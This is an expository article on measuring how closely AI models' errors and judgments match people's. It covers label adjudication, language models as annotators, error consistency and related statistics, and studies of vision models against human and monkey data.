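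People can share a misconception, and few can identify a rare dog breed, so some items need adjudication, in which experts examine the evidence and settle the answer. Researchers can also give more weight to reliable annotators. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label, and a statistical method estimated each person's error rates from everyone's answers. This worked better than a majority vote. The process left 3,163 of the 50,000 images without a label.

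Reviewers can also be biased towards human answers. After their five participants finished, Shankar and colleagues mixed model predictions in with the human ones before reviewing them, and the participants could not look up their own answers. They added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images and changed the labels of 239, partly because they knew the classes better than in the first review.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports an expert review of the remaining errors of top ImageNet models, which had scored up to about 97% even when several labels could count as correct. The reviewers found that nearly half of these errors were not mistakes, but that about 40% were obviously wrong. The obviously wrong answers are the place to look for simple mistakes, and nobody could have told them from the acceptable answers without the review.

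### Language models as annotators

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use language models to label data and to grade other models. They often treat agreement between several models as a sign of quality. Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, tested this assumption with YouTube comments about migration from Nepal. Three native speakers labelled 300 comments by attitude, motive, values and emotion. For 116 comments, at least two of the three marked the comment as expressing no stance on migration.

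GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same comments one at a time. They agreed with one another more than the native speakers did, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 against 0.55. But they also gave a full set of labels to all 116 comments that people had declined to label, a difference that measuring agreement among the models alone would not reveal.

The instructions caused most of the problem, because they required the models to label every comment. When the models could abstain, they did so on most of the 116, but also wrongly on 5% to 16% of the other comments. They still labelled some comments in which people saw no stance. For example, all three models labelled the question "How much can one genuinely save over there?" as favouring migration.

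To judge such results, researchers need a human ceiling, which is how much people agree with one another. The ceiling is too high if people are scored against labels they helped to set. On a scale that combines precision and recall, the native speakers averaged 0.80 against the final labels, but only 0.75 when each was scored against labels on which the other two agreed. The models that could abstain scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the second measure. A model can exceed a human ceiling because individuals often disagree with the majority, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would beat most of them.

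Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea of leaving one person out into a decision rule. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the model's answer or that person's answer agrees better with the remaining people's answers.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
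3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. The model wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

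Suppose that on 200 items the model agrees better with the others 14 times, the excluded crowd worker does so 20 times, and they tie on 166. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 90% and the worker's is 93%. With ε at 0.1, the model's share has to be significantly above 83%, and it is. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed with some choice of prompt, but those models date from 2024. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a method that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The method repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a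 standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

Passing the test means little if people don't agree with each other enough. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

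On the images used from CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets, the average person matched the original label 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Replacing one person's answers with GPT-5.6 Luna's lowered agreement from 0.88 to 0.65, so even a 2026 model can do much worse than people on tiny, blurry photographs.

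Neither test rules out simple mistakes. In the example with 200 items, the model would pass even if all the others had agreed with the crowd worker on the 20 items where the model did worse. Using models to supply the reference answers can also hide simple mistakes, because an error shared by the annotating model and the tested model counts as a correct answer. The same concern applies to studies of the whole input space, where a few people's judgments of sampled inputs stand in for human opinion.

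## Measuring whether a model and a person err on the same items

A person and a model can be equally accurate and still make different errors. Error consistency measures how much their errors overlap. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure. It applies Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to whether each of two observers was right or wrong on each item. Researchers have since found several weaknesses in error consistency and developed other measures that avoid some of them.

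### From shared errors to a score

For error consistency, the observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items that both observers got right or both got wrong. If they have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is therefore:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's formula then gives the error consistency:

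κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose that two observers each get 90 of 100 items right. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The score then depends only on how many of their ten errors they share:

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

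Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. In their model, the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and is independent on the rest. If both are equally accurate, κ equals the share of copied results. With a κ of 0.44, the second observer would repeat about five of the first one's ten errors, 4.4 by copying and 0.6 by chance.

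### The 2020 experiments

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that ten people had sorted into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair, after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For these, the correct category is that of the shape. A fourth experiment used ordinary photographs, with only two people.

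They compared these people with 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. Its makers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the part of the brain that recognises objects. These are some of the results on the cue conflict pictures:

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
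| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50, a standard network, and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made nearly the same errors as an ordinary network, but its errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would produce. Its highest agreement score with any one person was below the lowest score between two people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, but noted that even a high score would not have proved that the strategies were the same.

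### A gap in accuracy limits the score

Two observers can't agree on everything if one is more accurate than the other. The observed agreement is at most 1 minus the difference between their accuracies, and this limits κ too. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive the limit for an accuracy difference d:

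κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

A difference of 10 percentage points limits κ to 0.80, one of 30 points to 0.45, and one of 60 points to 0.12.

This matters a lot for the 2020 results. On the cue conflict pictures, people named the shape 78% of the time on average and ResNet-50 only 18% of the time. ResNet-50's error consistency of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible at those accuracies. The gap in accuracy was also wide on the line drawings, where people averaged 87% and the networks scored between 14% and 38%. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero in these two experiments and higher on the silhouettes, where the accuracies were closer. The low scores therefore partly reflect how many pictures the networks got wrong, which their accuracy already showed.

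The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained to rely on shape had an agreement score of 0.195 with people on the cue conflict pictures. But shape is the right answer for these pictures, so this network was presumably also more accurate, which would raise the maximum score it could reach.

In 2026, the model is often more accurate than the person. Suppose a person gets 75 of 100 items right and a model gets 99. If the person also missed the one item that the model missed, κ is 0.06, the highest value possible. If the person got that item right, κ is −0.02. The score therefore hardly depends on whether the model's only error is a simple mistake or one that many people make. If the model makes no errors, κ is 0 when the person makes at least one and undefined when the person makes none.

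Qian and colleagues found another problem in how the networks' answers were produced. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of, for example, all the dog breeds to get a score for "dog". On the line drawings, this averaging gave the networks strong preferences for some categories, and networks with the same preferences make the same errors. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new final step for the 16 categories, the results became more like those from their own data, in which networks agree with one another about as much as two monkeys do. The averaging may therefore explain part of the very high agreement between networks found in 2020.

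People and models can also effectively see different pictures even when they receive the same files. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used model-vs-human, a benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted or altered pictures, and blurred the pictures before giving them to a vision model, without retraining it. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The likely reason is that people had only a fifth of a second to look, and human vision picks up little fine detail in that time. The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average, which may have contributed to the rise in error consistency.

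Their result also undermines other researchers' suggestion that learning to generate images makes a model err more like people. Imagen, an image generator, held the previous record of 0.31, but it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and the same shrinking raised the ordinary model's score to 0.35.

Wolff and colleagues calculated that no set of answers could achieve an error consistency above 0.674 on this benchmark. The maximum is below 1 because people make different errors, and no single set of answers can match them all. A model would need an accuracy of 67% to reach this maximum, and the highest possible error consistency falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. If a model's accuracy keeps improving on such a benchmark, its error consistency must eventually fall, even if all its remaining errors are ones that people typically make.

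### People and networks with similar accuracy

A fairer test compares observers who are about equally accurate. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels, including the mistaken ones. On another 10,000 photographs, the classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, compared with 81.9% to 82.8% for three sets of human labels.

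The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other, but different mistakes from people. Liu, Wei and colleagues did not report error consistency, but it can be calculated for some pairs from their results on teams. They counted how often at least one member of a pair was right. For a classifier with 85.0% accuracy and a set of human labels with 81.9%, this was 95.8% of the photographs, so both were wrong on 4.2%. For the same classifier and a more accurate one (90.0%), it was only 92.3%, so both were wrong on 7.7%.

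| Partner of the 85.0% classifier | Both wrong, expected by chance | Both wrong, observed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (81.9% accurate) | 2.7% | 4.2% | 0.10 |
| Another classifier (90.0% accurate) | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.56 |

The difference in accuracy is small in both pairs, so it can't explain the low score with the human labels. Some of the human errors were probably slips that nobody else was likely to repeat, and human labels also shared fewer mistakes with one another than the classifiers did. Still, the result supports the view that networks of this kind err more like one another than like people.

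Liu, Wei and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers agreed because they shared training labels or a network design. Classifiers trained on different sets of human labels still agreed with one another more than with people, and so did classifiers with different designs. For both checks, they used subsets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that the many easy photographs would not dominate the comparison. All the classifiers learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the result may not hold for other datasets or for the much larger models of 2026.

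### How many items it takes

In the example with 100 items and ten errors each, every additional shared error raises κ by 0.11, so a single score from such a small test means little. Two observers with unrelated errors would share no errors about a third of the time. About 6% of the time they would share at least three, which gives a κ of 0.22 or more.

For years, researchers usually reported error consistency without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues show how to calculate one by bootstrapping. A program draws N items at random from a test of N items, with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates κ for this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the κ values form the confidence interval.

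The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items, roughly the gap between people and machines on model-vs-human. With few items and accuracies near 0% or 100%, the estimates also tend to be too low, because one observer makes no errors in some of the random sets and κ is then 0.

Most experiments in model-vs-human had four to six human participants. Klein and colleagues recalculated the scores of 52 networks on it using random sets of the data. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, so this gap is probably real. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the recalculated ones, so about 6% of the pairs swapped places.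 On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the other top ten networks could have been the second-best.

They recommend at least 1,000 items per observer and an accuracy of around 75% and never above 90%. Ideally, people would get exactly half of the items right. In that case, κ equals the share of copied results even if the model's accuracy differs.

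Much smaller tests are still in use. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. Its version of the error consistency formula uses the share of the ten people who got each item right, instead of one person's result, so a model's error on a silhouette that everyone recognised counts as complete disagreement. Four closed models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the average error consistency between two people. But a confidence interval from 80 items is more than twice as wide as one from 400, other things being equal, so these models' true consistency with people could be noticeably higher or lower than their scores.

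A model's errors also vary between runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on following paths in pictures, with 300 images per model and three runs each. Error consistency between runs of the same model was 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.64 for Kimi K3. A model with error consistency as low as Kimi K3's between its own runs is unlikely to have much higher consistency with a person.

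### Which wrong answer they gave

Error consistency ignores what the wrong answers were. If two observers both misidentify a bear, the measure counts this as agreement even if one calls it a cat and the other a book. In the path-following test, the answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time, far more often than random guessing would produce. Error consistency also counts the other shared failures as agreement, although the runs gave different answers.

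In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) proposed misclassification agreement, which measures whether two observers make the same wrong choices. It takes only the items that both got wrong and applies Cohen's kappa to the labels they gave. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students miss the same question, the question may just be hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding.

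Suppose two observers get the same 40 images wrong and give the same wrong label for 22 of them, or 55%. If their labels would match 10% of the time by chance, misclassification agreement is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.50.

The measure needs at least three possible answers. In a yes-or-no task each item has only one wrong answer, so two observers who are both wrong always agree. The measure also needs many items that both observers get wrong, and there are few of these when both observers are accurate. In the example of two observers at 90% accuracy, even a fairly high κ of 0.44 left only five items to compare.

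Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found pairs of observers with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted pictures that both observers usually got wrong. Other pairs had the opposite combination, mostly where both observers were accurate. Overall, the most similar pairs were two models, and the least similar were a model and a person.

They also proposed class-level error similarity, which compares how often each observer mistakes one class for another, such as bears for cats. It requires only a table of each observer's errors, so the observers need not have seen the same images. But two observers could get a high score by confusing the same classes on different images.

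Difficulty strongly affects all of these measures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much they lowered human accuracy. Clear pictures produced too few errors to compare. On the most distorted pictures, people did no better than chance and rarely shared errors even with one another, so a model's low agreement with them would mean little.

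On moderately distorted pictures, people had higher error consistency with one another than with the models, although several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. These models often failed on different pictures than people did, but when a model and a person failed on the same picture, their wrong answers were similar.

### How close the answer was

Marking answers as right or wrong also discards information about how close each answer was to going the other way. Two observers may both recognise a cat, one easily and the other only just. In signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, an observer choosing between two classes combines the evidence into a single number, the decision variable, and picks a class by comparing that number with a threshold. Decision variable correlation measures whether two observers' decision variables rise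 and fall together from image to image, so it can detect a difference even between observers who never make an error.

Qian and colleagues estimate the decision variable from activity inside a brain or a network:

1. Record the activity that each image produces, and reduce it to 25 dimensions.
2. For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, find the direction that best separates them.
3. Use each image's position along this direction as its decision variable.
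4. Within each class, correlate the two observers' decision variables across images, and average the results over all classes and pairs.
5. Correct for noise by splitting each observer's neurons or network units into two halves. If the correlation between observers is 0.3 but the two halves of the same observer correlate at only 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

Correlating within a class is important because any two accurate observers would correlate highly across both classes just by telling cars from chairs.

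The recordings came from 100 neurons in each of two macaque monkeys as they viewed 3,200 images in eight classes. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between a monkey and each of 43 networks averaged 0.29, which is lower but still clearly above chance.

The monkeys viewed the images without making choices, so the decisions are reconstructions that assume the best possible use of the recorded activity. The study used only two monkeys, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalising to people. Comparable recordings from people are hard to get, and outside researchers can't access the internal activity of closed models. An older version of the method, by Stephen Sebastian and Wilson Geisler, needs only answers but works only for tasks with two options.

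### Whether people and models are unsure about the same images

The spread of human answers is another source of graded evidence, and one that needs no recordings. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For people, p(c) is the share who chose class c, and for a model it is the probability the model gives that class. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the answers become more evenly split.

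Mendes and colleagues tested six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on three sets of images. The highest correlations with human uncertainty were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.35 on ImageNet-16H (photographs with added noise), and 0.005 on CIFAR-N (CIFAR-10 photographs with new human labels). They concluded that there was no clear correlation. This seems too strong for the first two sets, where the correlations were weak but statistically significant. Even so, at a correlation of 0.35, human uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the model's uncertainty.

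CIFAR-N has only a few human answers per image, compared with about 50 in CIFAR-10H, so its measure of human uncertainty is crude. This can't fully explain its lower correlation, because ImageNet-16H also has only a few answers per image and gave the highest correlation. Training on the spread of human answers instead of single labels raised the three correlations to 0.34, 0.47 and 0.09. All the networks were ResNets, a small and old design, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

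Liu, Wei and colleagues found that the relationship between human and classifier accuracy depends on whether difficulty is measured from people or from classifiers. Photographs on which people took longer or disagreed more were harder for both. But when the photographs were sorted by classifier confidence, human accuracy rose only about a ninth as steeply as classifier accuracy. People were also more accurate than the classifiers on the photographs with the lowest classifier confidence, so replacing a classifier's least confident answers with human ones improved accuracy, even though the human labels were less accurate overall.

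### Choosing a statistic

None of these statistics counts simple mistakes. Error consistency treats a model's error on an item that people find easy as a disagreement, but it does the same with a person's slip on an item that the model got right. Misclassification agreement leaves out every item that the person got right, so it leaves out simple mistakes altogether. To find them, researchers have to look at the individual items that a model missed and at how people answered each one. The statistics answer broader questions, and each needs different data:

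| Statistic | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Right or wrong for both observers on the same items, preferably 1,000 or more, with similar accuracies | Do they fail on the same items more often than chance would produce? |
| Misclassification agreement | Both observers' labels for the same items, with at least three options and many shared errors | When both fail, do they give the same wrong answer? |
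| Class-level error similarity | A table of each observer's errors, possibly on different items | Do they confuse the same classes? |
| Decision variable correlation | Internal activity of both observers on the same items, or their answers if there are only two options | Do they find the same items clear or borderline? |
| Correlation of uncertainty | Several human answers per item and the model's probabilities | Is the model unsure where people disagree? |

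## Whether more accurate models err more like people

As image classifiers approached human accuracy, their errors became more like people's, at least on some kinds of picture. Gains beyond human accuracy have not reliably made the errors more similar, and the most accurate models score lower on some other measures of similarity to people. Training on human judgments has made models agree with people more often about which pictures are alike.

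### The accuracy gap closed first

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers. Its 17 experiments, which became the model-vs-human benchmark, used line drawings, silhouettes, and photographs with changes such as blur, noise or low contrast.

People got about 72% of these pictures right on average, though they saw each one for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, got 56%. A large vision transformer (a design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) reached 73% after training on 14 million images. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images that another network had labelled, reached 83%.

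These scores may also overstate how well networks handle unfamiliar pictures. ImageNet-C, a standard test from 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression errors to ImageNet photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar images are easy to find in LAION-400M, a huge training set of web images. Such pictures are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on this kind of data.

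Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should rarely appear on the web. One replaces each tile of a photograph with another picture of similar colour, and another pastes small patches of other photographs across it. The new pictures are about 70 away from the web images on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and gave 11,400 answers. Each of them saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one. The best person and the best model differ from row to row in this table:

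| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch effects | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and do far better on the other three. The models had an advantage because they were trained on ImageNet, which is also the source of the test photographs. The stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used what was left of the background. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, also above the average person's score.

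### Different errors above human accuracy

The 2021 experiments also showed whether networks and people missed the same pictures. On the same benchmark, error consistency between two people averages 0.43. For five of the networks, Geirhos and colleagues found:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
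| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student was nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more like people's. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, had the highest error consistency of all 52 networks.

The relationship between accuracy and error consistency depended on the pictures. People did better than the networks in five experiments, which used line drawings, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. In these experiments, higher accuracy almost perfectly predicted higher error consistency with people. In the other 12, where the best networks beat people, the more accurate networks did not make errors more like people's.

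A difference in accuracy limits error consistency, which explains part of this pattern. The limit rises as a network approaches human accuracy and falls as the network improves beyond it. Still, average accuracies of 83% and 72% would allow an error consistency of up to about 0.69. The gap is wider in some of the experiments, but it's unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.169, so Noisy Student probably did miss different pictures than people did.

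The LAION-C results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues give two ranges for the error consistency between models and people, 0.15 to 0.45 with their chart and 0 to 0.4 in their main text. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But both ranges cover old and new models together. Also, only one person answered each picture, so agreement between people can't be measured and used as a human ceiling. Two people average 0.43 on the earlier benchmark, so 0.45 might not be low.

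Li and colleagues also seem to have calculated each score over mild and strong distortions together. This raises error consistency because nearly everyone does well on the mild ones and badly on the strong ones. The 2021 scores don't have this problem because they are averages over separate conditions. On the checkerboard pictures, by contrast, error consistency can't be higher than about 0.03, because the best model is 98.6% accurate and the average person is 53.1% accurate. This limit applies even if people also make all of the model's few errors.

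The title of Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* suggests that models become less similar to people as they become more accurate. The evidence for this comes from one of their four tasks, naming 80 silhouettes, because only this task has both an independent correct answer and individual human responses. People were 71.9% accurate, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Of those 34 models, 30 had an error consistency with people below the human ceiling of 0.489.

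In these results, more accurate models did not reliably err more like people. Accuracy and error consistency tended to rise together across all 45 models, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But among the 34 models that beat people, the correlation between the two published scores is only about 0.06, and most of these models still made somewhat different errors from people.

The four models that reached the human ceiling were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Newer versions did not always err more like people. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but scored 0.329 compared with 0.589. The test used only 80 silhouettes, so some of this difference may be noise.

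A model that errs like people on silhouettes may still differ from them on another task. Athreya and Malladi showed models 500 sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common human answer 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have got by always choosing the same position. GPT-5.5 did so most often, 56% of the time.

### What made errors more human-like

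In a 2021 statistical analysis of the 52 networks, Geirhos and colleagues linked larger training sets and transformer designs to higher error consistency. The evidence was much stronger for larger training sets, which made the biggest difference. Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, had little effect.

They also tried to find out why CLIP did so well. Its advantage seems to come from combining caption training with a transformer. Caption training didn't help by itself, because a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 handled most distortions poorly. The amount of data was not enough to explain the advantage, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. Better labels didn't explain it either, as a ResNet-50 did not improve when it was trained on CLIP's labels for all of ImageNet.

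A network's training data can affect its errors more than its design does. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are different convolutional networks, but when both were trained on ImageNet, their error consistency on edge drawings was 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of various paintings, had an error consistency of only 0.10. The gap was much smaller on silhouettes, with 0.71 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, patterns that work on those images but not in general.

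Errors can also become more human-like while accuracy falls. Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it. The strongest version of this training raised ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 0.178 to 0.240, while its accuracy on the distorted pictures fell from 55% to 50%.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues reanalysed the human data from 2021 to see whether the most human-like kind of network depends on how hard the pictures are. A blur setting and a contrast setting have no common scale, so they measured each distortion by its effect on people:

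Δ = (mean of L on distorted pictures − mean of L on clear pictures) / standard deviation of L on clear pictures

Here L = ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is one participant's accuracy. On clear pictures, L had a mean of 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowered everyone's accuracy to 70%, L would be 0.85 and Δ would be about −4.6. At 50%, Δ would be about −7.6.

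Xu and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the distortions into four groups by their Δ, then ranked models on the middle two groups, leaving out the easiest and hardest. For each of 31 models, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A value of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

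| Difficulty for people | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| High | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Almost all models had lower error consistency with people than people had with each other. The vision transformers often had the highest accuracy on clear pictures but the least human-like errors on moderately distorted ones, so accuracy on clear pictures was a poor predictor of how human-like a model's errors were.

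These rankings don't isolate the effect of design. The convolutional networks had all trained on ImageNet alone, while the vision-language models had trained on much larger sets of images with text. The transformer group also included EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. Most of the models are several years old, which may be why none came as close to people as the best closed models did on silhouettes.

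### Worse models of primate vision

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that networks are becoming worse models of primate vision as their accuracy improves. Their evidence comes from monkeys' neurons and from the parts of a picture that people and networks use, not from shared errors.

Researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while the monkeys looked at pictures. They fitted each network's internal activity to the neurons' responses to some pictures and checked how well it predicted the responses to others. In one set of recordings, predictions improved with networks' accuracy on ImageNet up to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Predictions got worse among networks with higher accuracy.

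Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings and found a similar reversal. About 30% of these networks had human-level accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per picture, and four did better than people. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

The third comparison used an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that help to identify the object. The researchers mapped how strongly each network's decision depended on each pixel, then compared this map with the human one. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched much less closely and often depended on backgrounds or watermarks.

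Three comparisons show the same pattern, so a coincidence is unlikely, but each has limits. The trend lines for the recordings follow the best network at each level of accuracy, not the average one. Pixel maps are only a rough guide to which parts of an image a network uses, and they may suit some network designs better than others. The comparisons did not include large vision-language models such as GPT-5.5.

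The decline also doesn't mean that an accurate network has to be unlike a brain. Linsley and colleagues describe Harmonization, a method that trains a network to classify pictures and to match the human maps. It improved predictions of the monkeys' neurons and made the networks' sensitivity to adversarial attacks more like people's. They see this as evidence that neural networks can still become better models of vision, but not just by training on more internet images.

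### Training models on human judgments

AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and several German research institutes, also suggests that similarity to people and performance can improve together. It uses people's answers to odd-one-out questions. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes an example with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

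A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and similar pictures should get similar lists. Among three pictures, the model's odd one out is the one left after setting aside the two with the most similar lists. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) introduced this way of comparing models with people. It also showed that a simple transformation of the representations, fitted to human answers, raised agreement on new pictures.

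Human answers are expensive, however. THINGS, the main dataset, has millions of them but covers only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained directly on so few pictures would quickly overfit and lose many of its earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, avoided this in three steps:

1. They froze a vision model and trained only a small addition to it on the THINGS answers. The result, the teacher, matched 61.7% of human answers to new questions. Because people disagree, the most that any model could be expected to match was about 66.7%.
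2. The teacher sorted about a million ImageNet pictures into clusters. The researchers used the clusters to assemble millions of sets of three, usually with two related pictures and one less related. For each set, the teacher gave each picture a probability of being the odd one out.
3. Other vision models, the students, trained to reproduce these probabilities.

The training penalty in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

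KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives starfish 80%, cat 15% and fox 5%, while the student gives them 40%, 45% and 15%. The penalty is 0.33, and it falls to 0 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student also learns the teacher's level of confidence.

The researchers collected new answers from about 500 people to test the student models, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025). The biggest gains were on questions that compare very different things, such as animals and vehicles. Before the training, models gave the most common human answer to about 35% to 57% of these questions, compared with 33% for guessing. Afterwards, they gave it to 66% to 69%.

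The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that the image classifier ViT-L was the worst model before training and the best after it. The 93.5% improvement in the Max Planck Society's announcement is ViT-L's relative gain, from about 35% to 69%.

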